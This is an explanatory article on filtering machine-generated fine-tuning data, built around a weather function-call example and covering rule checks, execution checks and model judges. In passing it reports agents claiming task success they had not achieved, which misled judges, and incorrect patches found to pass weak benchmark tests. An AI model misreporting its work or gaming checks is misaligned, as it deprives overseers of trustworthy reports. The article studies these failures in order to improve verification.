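# Checking machine-generated fine-tuning data with rules and with model judges

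## Synthetic fine-tuning data and the faults it contains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing language model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Companies use it to fit a general model to a narrower job, such as writing in a fixed format or operating a firm's internal software. People once wrote most of the examples, but other language models now write many of them. An example written wholly or partly by a model is called synthetic. The model that writes it is called the generator, or the teacher when a smaller model is trained on its examples.

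Generators make mistakes, so builders usually check the examples before training on them. Rule-based checks accept or reject each example with a fixed program, such as a parser or a script that runs any code in it. Model-based checks use a language model to judge whether each example is correct, relevant or grounded in its source.

### How a model learns from an example

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning takes a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and measures how improbable that response is under the model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ToolACE*, a paper on training models to use software tools, write this quantity, the loss, as:

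H(x, y) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The fine-tuning loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives each response token, based on the prompt and the response so far, averaged over the response. The average excludes the prompt's tokens. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss.

The formula does not depend on whether the response is true. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9 and some wrong token 0.05. The loss at that position is about 0.1 for an example with the correct token and about 3.0 for one with the wrong token. Training raises the target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.10 for the correct token and 0.95 for the wrong one, so the faulty example changes the model more at that position than the correct example does. Correct examples elsewhere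 in the set counteract the error but do not cancel it completely. If a tenth of the examples for some kind of prompt contain the same mistake, the loss is lowest for a model that makes the mistake a tenth of the time.

Liu and colleagues also use the loss to estimate how hard an example is for a given model. They treat a loss that stays high after fine-tuning as a sign that the example may be too complex for the model to learn. A wrong answer can also keep the loss high, so the loss alone does not distinguish hard examples from incorrect ones.

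In a longer dialogue, the builder has some choice about which messages the model learns to imitate. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do research on training data, lets the agent decide which messages count towards the loss and which serve only as context. The model does not learn to reproduce an error in a context message, but it does learn to continue from a dialogue that contains the error.

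Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow matrices beside each weight matrix. The product of these two matrices acts as a correction to the weight matrix. Because their computing power was limited, Liu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with a rank (the narrow dimension of the trained matrices) of 16 and a scaling constant, alpha, of 32.

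### Why models write the data, and how little of it there can be

Synthetic data is used partly because human-annotated data on tool use is expensive to collect at scale (*SENTINEL*, 2026) and manual labelling is slow (*Autodata*, 2026). Generators can also supply cases that are rare in real text, and possibly harder ones than people write. *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes business and legal restrictions on enterprise systems, data and database schemas (the layouts of the tables) that severely constrain training on them.

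The basic method of generating fine-tuning data goes back to Self-Instruct (2022), which prompts a model to write new tasks, given a few examples or none. Newer pipelines target gaps in the existing data. In *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent reads the model's evaluation results in every round and writes examples only for skills that the existing pool covers too thinly, such as repeating an instruction word for word without using commas.

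Some synthetic sets are large: Dai (2026), in *WorkFactory*, reports 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. But sets of about two thousand are common enough in recent work. One of the training sets in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), for a 27-billion-parameter model that solves the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, has 2,053 examples, of which 1,000 are explanations of synthetic puzzles. (This is not a small amount of text. The set runs to 25.1 million tokens of reasoning, or around 12,000 per example.)

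A current example is AutoSynthData, a pipeline from the software company ServiceNow, which Esakkiraja's *AutoSynthData* (2026) announced on October 2. PyTorchKR's *AutoSynthData* (2026), a Korean write-up, compared the announcement with the benchmark's paper and public files. The pipeline starts from tasks that the target model fails and a stronger teacher solves. A single failure is only a clue to what the model lacks, so the pipeline generates new tasks that require the same skill in other situations. It then runs them in a simulated company environment and keeps those that pass verification.

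ServiceNow fine-tuned Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, an open model from Google, on 2,000 of these samples. It tested the fine-tuned model on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks with 512 tools, where scripts check the database after the model has finished. The average share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 20.45% to 27.65% on tasks that span several business systems, and from 18.77% to 27.18% on IT service management.

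These gains are real, but they were measured on the same tasks that the pipeline used to decide what to teach. ServiceNow also used this benchmark to choose the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). The result is therefore no evidence of improvement in an unfamiliar environment, and PyTorchKR notes that ServiceNow limits its conclusions in the same way in its post. The tests are also small. The public files contain 88 tasks of the first type and 103 of the second, so if ServiceNow scored the model on all of them, the model solved roughly six more tasks of the first type and nine more of the second than before. ServiceNow did not release the training data with the announcement, so outsiders cannot count the faulty samples among the 2,000.

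In a set of that size, each example's share is more than fifty times what it would be in Dai's set, and twenty bad examples make up one percent of the data.

### Function calling and a running example

Much of the research on checking synthetic data concerns function calling, also called tool use. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* as a model's ability to invoke external functions, programming interfaces (APIs) or user-defined tools in response to a user's query. The model writes the call as text, other software runs the function and returns the result, and the model then answers the user.

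Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, a pipeline that generates function-calling data and checks it, illustrate the idea with the weather in Palo Alto. Let the user's question be "What is the weather in Palo Alto today?" The prompt also contains a definition of the available tool, here in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the weather in a city on a given day",
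  "parameters": {
    "city": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "day": {"type": "string", "enum": ["today", "tomorrow"], "required": true}
  }
}
```

The correct response is a call that fits both the definition and the question:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto", "day": "today"}}
```

The question, the definition and the call together make one training example. Records for more complex work contain more; *FABRIC* (Verma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a trace of what happened when the calls ran.

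BFCL, the leaderboard that Patil and colleagues describe, is the standard test of this skill. Its main scoring method parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name, arguments and values. It then checks for the right function name, the required parameters and the right data types. This method scales to thousands of functions because it doesn't need to execute the calls. The 2024 version that Liu and colleagues used for APIGen had 2,000 test cases and also ran some of the calls to check that they worked. Other cases test whether a model abstains when it should.

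BFCL has changed a good deal since then, so the same score can mean different things on different versions. The project's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four. The first covers single and parallel calls, the second adds functions from companies and open-source contributors, and the third adds conversations of several turns. The fourth tests web search and memory and, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, sensitivity to format. In 2025 Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls like the weather one, while memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

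### Six kinds of fault

The weather example can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Fault | What the training example contains |
| --- | --- |
| Malformed output | The call lacks its closing brace, so a parser cannot read it |
| A call that cannot run | The call names `get_forecast`, which does not exist, or omits `city` |
| A call that runs but answers the wrong question | `day` is "tomorrow", although the user asked about today |
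| An invented argument value | The user asks only "What is the weather today?", and the call still has "Palo Alto" as the city |
| A near-duplicate | Forty rewordings of the Palo Alto question appear in the set, all with the same call |
| An unwanted trait of style or character | The call is correct, but the answer that follows it opens by flattering the user |

The first two are mostly mechanical. In the APIGen data, Liu and colleagues found arguments outside the feasible range, wrong types, missing required parameters, and made-up functions or parameters. Tasks that include a whole computing environment can fail in more places. *NexForge* (2026), a pipeline for agent tasks, produced 2,000 packages of command-line work, and 53 of them yielded no valid trace. Some had a faulty setup file, some would not run in the sandbox, and some ran but produced nothing usable. Without the part of the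 pipeline that supplies a scenario for each task, the number of packages with no valid trace rose to 106. All 2,000 packages of office work yielded at least one valid trace.

A function call that doesn't match the user's request is harder to spot, because it can still return a valid result. The APIGen paper gives the case of a user who makes several requests and gets results for only one. Someone who asks about the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris needs two calls to `get_weather`, but a single call for Palo Alto runs without an error. Dai describes a related fault in the task itself. When the information a task depends on is missing or inconsistent, the teacher model may be unable to carry it out, and the example is less useful for training.

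ToolACE (Liu et al.) defines a parameter value as fabricated if it appears in neither the user's query nor the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation). A fabricated value differs from a wrong one in that no correct value was available. If the user hasn't named a city, for example, the model should ask for one, and training on examples that fill one in teaches it to guess.

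Generators can also invent the tools. *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) criticises an earlier pipeline, AgentInstruct, for writing or hypothesising API descriptions from source code alone and never checking them against a real one. *EnterpriseSynth* starts from the real specification instead, which it describes as "leaving nothing to hallucinate". That seems right for the tools but too strong for the values passed to them, since the generator in the table above made up the city even though the definition of `get_weather` was real.

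Near-duplicates differ from the other faults in that each example may be sound on its own, but together they teach the model the same thing repeatedly. The best evidence that this matters is indirect. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Toshev, 2026), which draws on 849 trained models and 458,752 tasks, finds that as the data budget grows, adding variety in tools and databases helps more than adding tasks. The study varied diversity and did not plant duplicates, but forty versions of one weather question are an extreme case of adding tasks without adding variety. Overlap with the test questions is a separate problem because it inflates the score. *AutoSFT* guards against it by looking for word sequences that a new example shares with the evaluation sets.

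Unwanted traits need not involve any error of fact or format, and some of them pass through both kinds of check.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A check can let through a faulty example, which is a false acceptance, or throw out a sound one, which is a false rejection. According to PyTorchKR, ServiceNow requires the verifiers in AutoSynthData to reject any attempt that fails the task or breaks a constraint, and to accept every valid solution, including those that differ from the reference. Otherwise they reward wrong behaviour or penalise correct behaviour. In the weather example, a check that requires the exact string "Palo Alto" would reject a call with "Palo Alto, CA", which may work just as well.

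The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its examples that are faulty. A check's false acceptance rate is the share of faulty examples it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound examples it discards. Suppose a generator writes 2,000 examples and 200 are faulty, a noise rate of 10%. If a check accepts 40 of the 200 faulty examples and discards 90 of the 1,800 sound ones, its false acceptance rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is 5%. The filtered dataset has 1,750 examples, 40 of them faulty, so its noise rate is 2.3%.

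The same check leaves a much higher noise rate when more of the pool is faulty. If 600 of the 2,000 examples were faulty, it would pass 120 of them along with 1,330 sound ones, and the noise rate would be 8.3%. Generators differ by this much or more. In APIGen, the pass rate (the share of generated examples that pass the checks) ranged from 34% to 84% depending on which model wrote the data.

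## Rule-based checks: format, schema and execution

Rule-based checks normally give the same result every time and, unless they have to run something, use almost no compute per example. It therefore makes sense to start with the checks that use the least compute and run the others only on examples that pass. The pseudocode below puts the correct Palo Alto call through a typical sequence of checks.

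```text
call = parse_json(response)                     # valid JSON: pass
require call has "name" and "arguments"         # both present: pass
require call.name is in the tool list           # get_weather: pass
require every required parameter is present     # city and day: pass
require no parameter outside the definition     # no others: pass
for each argument:
    require the declared type                   # two strings: pass
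    require a listed value, if a list exists    # "today": pass; city has no list
    require a pattern match, if a pattern exists  # no patterns here
require question is not too close to kept ones  # first of its kind: pass
require no long word sequence from a test set   # none found: pass
result = run(call, time_limit)                  # returns today's weather
require result is not an error                  # pass
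```

The call without a closing brace fails to parse, the call to `get_forecast` fails because that tool is not on the list, and the call without `city` fails because that parameter is required. A call with `day` set to "tomorrow" passes every check, because "tomorrow" is a permitted value and the service has a forecast for it. A call with an invented city also passes, as does a correct call followed by an answer that flatters the user.

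### Parsing, names and arguments

The parser should be strict because the model learns from the response text, not the object parsed from it. Many JSON parsers keep only one value when a key appears twice. A call that contains `"day": "tomorrow"` and then `"day": "today"` may parse as a valid request for today, while the training text still contains both values. The same problem arises when a script extracts a JSON object from surrounding prose.

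In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how many faulty tool calls a checker accepts as its rules become stricter. Each of ten runs used 500 calls, all faulty.

| Rules in force | Faulty calls accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Required keys are present | 87.4% |
| … and the tool name is right | 74.8% |
| … and the argument values are right | 37.4% |
| … and there are no extra keys | 24.8% |
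| … and no key appears twice | 12.4% |
| … and the output is exactly one JSON object | 0% |

The rate falls in multiples of about an eighth, most likely because Ray used eight kinds of fault in roughly equal numbers. The percentages therefore reflect the test set rather than the errors of any real generator. The largest drop came from comparing the argument values with a known correct answer, which builders seldom have when they filter new synthetic examples. Without that rule, up to three eighths of Ray's faulty calls would have passed all the other rules.

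Ray also ran an open-source validator, jsonschema, on 80 faulty calls. It accepted none of them, but only because it could not parse the strings, so the result is not evidence that it catches schema errors. A filter's log should therefore list parsing failures separately from schema errors. If a generator wraps every call in a sentence, the parser will reject the whole batch, even though the calls themselves may be fine.

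Regular expressions also check only whether a string has the permitted form. A pattern that requires four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, accepts 2026-02-31 as a date, although February never has 31 days.

### The rule layer of ToolACE

A rule checker can cover the rest of a training example as well as the call. ToolACE (Liu et al.) lists fourteen example rules in four groups.

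| Group | What the rules test |
| --- | --- |
| Clarity of the API definition | The definition complies with JSON Schema and has all necessary fields |
| Executability of the call | The API name is in the tool list; all required parameters are present; their formats and patterns match the definition |
| Correctness of the dialogue | All necessary fields are present; the assistant's response is complete, not too long, and free of invalid characters and mixed languages |
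| Consistency of the sample | The call and the tool response name the same API; nothing conflicts with the format that the system prompt requires; the speakers appear in the right order; the tool response follows the call |

ToolACE does not execute any calls, despite the name of its second group of checks. Its checker looks up the function name, confirms that the required parameters are present and uses regular expressions to compare their values with the documented formats. Liu and colleagues give efficiency and lower deployment overhead as their reasons. Execution would often have been impossible, since the pool of 26,507 APIs includes both real ones and ones that a language model made up. Another model generates the tools' results. A call counts as executable if it fits the API's definition, so the example would pass even if the real weather service had no data for Palo Alto.

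*GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba pipeline that still uses this approach. Its rule checker also covers four areas without running any tools. One difference is that it compares the tool's results with what the assistant then tells the user. Each rule returns a pass or a fail with a hint for correction, which the later model-based and human checks can use.

### What a schema leaves open

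These checks can enforce only what the tool definition states, and most definitions state very little. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions and found that only 15.2% had a list of permitted values, a pattern, a format or a numeric limit. For the rest, a schema check can do little more than check the type. In `get_weather`, `day` has one of these constraints, but `city` accepts any string, so "Pluto" would pass. About 40% of the descriptions stated at least one constraint only in prose, which no validator can enforce.

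To see what happens to bad values, Li and colleagues sent altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. Leaving aside the variants that a server interpreted correctly, all 111 altered values produced an error where the schema contained the constraint. Where only the prose did, 44 of 61 failed silently: the service reported success and returned an empty or wrong result. The requests went through an intermediary, Monid, whose own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached the vendor. (All four researchers list Monid as an affiliation, and the vendors are not a random sample.)

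This suggests that running a call adds less than one might hope. A validator can enforce any constraint in the schema without running the call, and when the schema lacks a constraint, the service often accepts the bad value too.

Improving the tool definition may take less work than adding another check. Li and colleagues gave twelve models a parameter whose description gave only one of the eighteen accepted values as an example. The models chose a value that failed silently in all 88 scored attempts. After the accepted values were listed in the schema, this happened in none of 89. Such a list helps the generator as well as the validator, since only 3 of 395 calls then used a value outside it.

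Extra parameters also lead some models to invent values. When Li and colleagues showed the models a definition with twenty parameters, two models in every call filled in a parameter whose value was not available to them, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. A schema check accepts an invented value if its type is right, so a generator that does this could put the same fault into every example it writes.

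### Duplicates and overlap with tests

Exact duplicates are easy to remove. A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare short word sequences. The table below compares new questions with "What is the weather in Palo Alto today?", which is already in the set. The score is the number of three-word sequences the two questions share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| New question | Score | Correct call |
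| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell me the weather in Palo Alto today | 0.50 | The same |
| Will I need an umbrella in Palo Alto today? | 0.18 | The same |
| What is the weather in Palo Alto tomorrow? | 0.71 | Different |

A limit of 0.6 would remove the only question that needs a different call and keep both rewordings. In function-calling data, it helps to compare the calls too. A cap on the number of examples with an identical call would catch the forty Palo Alto questions from the first section, however the generator phrased them. The cap should be above one, since some variety of phrasing is useful.

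A search for word sequences shared with the test questions, as in AutoSFT, can also miss other kinds of overlap between training data and a test. Xu and colleagues took the 1,000 tools in GENESISFUNC from the evaluation set of BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard. New questions about those tools may share no long phrase with the test, but training on them still exposes a model to the test's tools. The GENESISFUNC paper labels its BFCL scores as in-domain and adds two outside benchmarks.

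### Running the call

An execution check needs a working service. APIGen, the 2024 pipeline from Salesforce, started from a public collection of 16,464 web APIs. Liu and colleagues removed any that had badly parsed documentation, took no parameters, returned errors or timed out, which left 3,539. They then added 134 Python functions. A weather lookup is harmless to run, but a call that sends an e-mail or books a hotel needs a test copy of the service.

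APIGen checks each example in three stages:

1. The format checker requires valid JSON with a query and an answer, and rejects calls whose functions or arguments are not in the given APIs.
2. The execution checker runs the call. Python functions run in a separate process, and web APIs return a result and a status code. The checker records why a call failed, for instance because of a wrong argument type or a timeout.
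3. The semantic checker, a language model, reads the query, the available functions and the execution results, and judges whether the results match the purpose of the query.

Four models each had a target of 40,000 candidates. The last column below shows the share of well-formed, executable examples that still failed on meaning. This column is not in the paper; it is the number of semantic failures divided by the number of examples that reached the semantic stage.

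| Generator | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Kept | Pass rate | Executable but failed on meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 34.42% | 31.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 38.46% | 34.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 65.96% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 84.15% | 6.0% |

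(The counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000, although the pass rate in the paper assumes 40,000.)

The semantic checker judged that nearly a third of the DeepSeek-Coder examples that ran without an error were wrong, compared with about one in seventeen for DeepSeek-V2. These are estimates because the checker makes mistakes, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the generators. Running without an error is much weaker evidence that an example is sound when a weak model wrote it.

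Liu and colleagues say that the format and execution stages typically remove most of the bad data, and they did for three of the four generators. For Mixtral-8x22B, the semantic stage removed 6,863 examples, slightly more than the 6,753 that the other two stages removed together. All four models are now old, and current generators presumably write fewer calls that fail to parse or run, so format and execution checks may not remove most of the bad data from a newer model.

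### Calls that run and are still wrong

Some of the errors that execution doesn't catch are the generator's, like the call for tomorrow's weather. Li and colleagues found a subtler case in a car-sales API whose description says that a vehicle's condition is "used or new". When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models entered "used", the nearest documented value, in all 23 attempts. The API had a code for certified cars, but it was undocumented. The call returned 21 plausible but wrong cars. A rule can't catch this error because both the call and the result look normal.

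In other cases, the service's response is misleading. Li and colleagues sent four versions of one request to a commercial people-search API, and it returned HTTP 200, the status code for success, for all four.

| Seniority | Company size | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | (left out) | 160,884 |

The API did not recognise `vice_president` and returned nothing. It required a comma in the size range, so it ignored the range written with a hyphen and returned people from companies of every size. An execution check that detects only errors would pass these calls, and the training example would then state a false number as fact.

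*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested each of fifteen free public research APIs with an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three queries that used a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the fifteen ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. The other five rejected the unknown names with an error. The largest discrepancy was in ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Three of the fifteen APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo.

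Rules can catch some of these failures. The line in the pseudocode that forbids parameters outside the definition rejects a misnamed filter before the call runs, provided that the definition is right. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models documentation for nine of the APIs with one filter name slightly wrong, and the models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. A check against each API's published parameter list reduced this to 21.0%. Most of the remaining errors came from APIs such as arXiv's, where the filter is part of a free-text query and a parameter list doesn't cover it. The experiment tested agents performing tasks, but a teacher model that writes training examples against live services can make the same mistakes.

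A typo in the value of a valid filter gets past the parameter list, and to detect it the checker has to send more queries. One method changes the filter's value and runs the call again. If the count stays the same, the API probably ignored the filter. This caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. Another method uses the fact that, for any condition C added to a query A,

N(A and C) + N(A and not C) = N(A)

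where N is the count that the API returns. If 150 of the 400 samples in a catalogue come from tumours, the query for tumour samples and the query for all others should return 150 and 250. An API that ignores the condition returns 400 both times, and 800 is not 400. On the three APIs that ignored misspelt values, these two methods flagged all fifteen misspelt queries and none of the fifteen correct ones. The second method needs two extra queries for every condition, and it breaks down if some records have no value for the field.

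Tests for code have the same weakness, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. In a small experiment, Ray tried 16 incorrect programs and 4 correct ones. A checker that ran only the visible tests, and also accepted programs that merely printed the expected text, passed all 16 incorrect programs. When the checker used hidden tests and checked each program's return value, it rejected all 16 and kept the 4 correct ones.

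Larger studies find smaller but substantial gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one, the original tests of the MBPP coding benchmark accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong. In another, which sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. An ordinary generator doesn't search for weak tests, so its incorrect patches should pass less often.

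### Sound answers that rules reject

For mathematics, a rule-based checker typically extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi find that these checkers, unlike code tests, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for answers the checker accepts, but the same checkers can filter fine-tuning data.

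Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. The paper gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equal answers that a rule may treat as different. The checkers also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them, so using a better teacher may make the problem worse.

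In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that one such checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these cases found only one mistake. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, differences in formatting and differences in notation. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it is not the checker's false rejection rate. The responses came from a model that answered each of about 250,000 problems four times. If nearly all the responses were in the required format, the checker discarded roughly a tenth of the correct ones, which is not far from what Huang and colleagues found.

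Much of the loss is avoidable. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and passed them to four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. The lowest and highest rates came from different programs, but two configurations of a single library also disagreed on half of the answers. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a few lines of code that tidy both answers before comparing them should prevent most of these. Real responses don't contain such variations in the same proportions, so Xin's percentages are not false rejection rates for a real dataset.

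One of the four checkers accepted every rewrite that it managed to judge, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites. A pipeline that treats a crash as a rejection would discard all of those. The same checker also accepted some wrong answers in a pattern that overall averages would hide. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

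Builders can apply Xin's method to their own filters before they discard anything. For function calls, they can take a few hundred calls known to be correct, change the order of the arguments or the spacing, and count how many the filter still accepts.

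## Model-based checks: how to ask a judge and how to test it

A language model can compare the meaning of a call with that of the question, so it can catch the call for tomorrow's weather that passed every rule. To use a model as a filter, the builder writes a prompt with instructions and the example, and a short program converts the model's reply into a decision to keep or discard the example.

Even that conversion can go wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty Python programs. The researchers could not use 9.7% of the verdicts because fields in the JSON replies were missing or did not match. Counting such replies as rejections discards sound examples, and counting them as acceptances lets examples in unchecked. Running the judge again is usually better.

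### One question or several

Liu and colleagues found that judging a whole ToolACE sample for correctness at once was too complex for a model and often gave unsatisfactory results, though they give no figures. They split the question into three and gave each part to a separate judge. In the weather example, the three questions would catch different faults.

| Question for the judge | Example that should fail |
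| --- | --- |
| Does every argument value come from the user's query or the system prompt? | The user asks "What is the weather today?" and the call has "Palo Alto" as the city |
| Does the response complete the user's task and follow all instructions? | The user asks about today and the call has "tomorrow" |
| Does the simulated tool response fit the API definition? | `get_weather` returns a list of hotels |

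A pipeline that runs real calls, unlike ToolACE, can leave out the question about simulated responses.

Narrow questions still need careful wording. Suppose the user asks, "Do I need an umbrella in Palo Alto tonight?" The right value for `day` is "today", a word the user never used, so a judge that looked for the exact value in the query or the system prompt would reject a sound example. The following prompt (an illustration, not ToolACE's own) allows for this:

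```text
Below are a system prompt, a user's question, a tool definition and a tool call.
For each argument, quote the words in the system prompt or the question
that support its value. The words may imply the value without repeating it:
"tonight" supports "today". If no words support it, write NONE.
On the last line, write PASS if every argument has support, otherwise FAIL.
```

The quotations have a second use, since a simple rule can confirm that the quoted words really occur in the question.

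Separate questions also show the builder why examples fail, which a single verdict would not. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which builds training data for agents that delegate work to other agents, has a judge apply several criteria and keeps only the runs that pass them all. The judge rejected 1,542 of 4,413 runs. Of these, 895 had an incorrect or incomplete result, 431 did not genuinely follow the supplied procedure, 385 looked unnatural and 129 touched protected files. Some runs failed in more than one way.

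However, each question adds its own false rejections. If four judges each wrongly reject 5% of sound examples, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly reject about 19%.

### A yes or no, or a score

*DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching models the content of new documents, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs about technical manuals. Each pair could get up to three points for accuracy, two for relevance, two for clarity and three for usefulness. The researchers kept only pairs with the maximum total of 10, so each rating in effect became a yes-or-no question of whether the pair earned full marks.

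A lower cutoff makes more use of the scale, but models don't seem to use scales very consistently. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of recorded runs in which an agent operates a computer. The best judges were right about 90% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task. When they also had to grade the successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request, the best judge's average recall across the grades was only 63.5%. The judges ranked runs better than they graded them, and they gave nearly every run the top mark for matching the request. A builder who uses scores should therefore set the cutoff from examples that people have labelled, not from the wording of the scale.

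A filter doesn't need the exact score. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models to predict the scores that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gave to solutions of maths and science problems. The classifiers' F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was roughly 50–60% for predicting the exact score from 1 to 5, and 80–90% for predicting whether it was at least 4. Some of that difference arises because two classes are easier to guess than five. When used to filter training data, the classifiers did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and both beat random selection. The study treats DeepSeek-V3's scores as correct, so the percentages measure how well the classifiers reproduce those scores, not how well either they or DeepSeek-V3 detect errors.

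### What the judge sees

A judge can check a claim only against its prompt or what it learned in training. In DKL, the judge's prompt included the question and the reference answer but not the manual they came from. The judge could detect a vague answer, such as one that listed a program's memory use as "not specified". It could not check a command against the manual, although accuracy counted for three of the ten points.

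Giving a judge more evidence can mislead it as well as help it. Sun and colleagues gave their judges the last five screenshots of each run and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Changing which screenshots were included changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the judges were relying mostly on the agent's own account. Many of their errors were on runs in which the agent reported a success it had not achieved. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so that does not solve the problem either.

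For the weather call, the judge needs at least the question, the tool definition, the call and the result. If the call takes a calendar date instead of "today", the judge also needs the date of the conversation.

### Having the judge do the task

The builder can have a model perform the task and use a program to compare the outcomes, instead of asking the model for its opinion of an example. Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on spreadsheet formulas in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*.

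They took 7,833 pairs of a table and a formula from public Excel workbooks and had GPT-4 write a description of each formula in plain English. The formulas were real, and only the descriptions were synthetic. A model fine-tuned on this data learns to write the formula from the description and the table, so a wrong description teaches it a wrong formula. GPT-4 then checked the descriptions in three ways:

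- **Classification.** GPT-4 saw the table, the formula and the description, and answered yes or no to whether the description fitted.
- **Python code.** GPT-4 saw only the table and the description and wrote a Python program. The check ran the program and compared its output with the formula's, row by row.
- **Output prediction.** GPT-4 saw the same two things and wrote the output column directly, without code.

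The last two checks required every row to match, with a tolerance of 0.05 for numbers and some leeway for text. Classification kept 67% of the examples, Python code 52% and output prediction 29%. All three checks accepted 1,607 examples, and 1,403 passed none.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and tested them on 139 formula tasks from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The table shows the estimated percentage of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts.

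| Training data | Examples | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| Everything | 7,833 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 32 |
| Passed classification | 5,246 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 40 |
| Passed Python code | 4,095 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 41 |
| Passed output prediction | 2,266 | 6 | 17 | 28 | 35 |
| Passed all three | 1,607 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 34 |

The clearest result is for GPT-4, which got worse when trained on all the data and better when trained on the examples that passed the classification or Python code filter. It scored nine points higher with the Python set than with the raw data, a difference of about a dozen tasks. GPT-3.5 did not improve with any version of the data. For Mistral, only the output prediction filter helped, and by one point. The other two lowered its score by two points, or about three tasks, so the results don't fully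 support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that filtering helped all four models.

The study gives little evidence that asking a judge to do the task works better than asking for its opinion. Classification came within a point of Python code on every model and kept 1,151 more examples. Output prediction was the worst filter for three of the four models. It probably rejected many sound descriptions because GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes, and the formulas it let through were simpler on average.

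A further comparison is better evidence that the checks detect something real. Singh and colleagues trained each model on 2,266 examples that a check had accepted and, separately, on the larger set of all the examples it had rejected. Training on the accepted examples gave the higher score in 11 of 12 cases and a tie in the other. Some of this advantage may come from differences in the formulas rather than errors in the descriptions. Nobody labelled the descriptions by hand, so the checks' false acceptance and false rejection rates are unknown.

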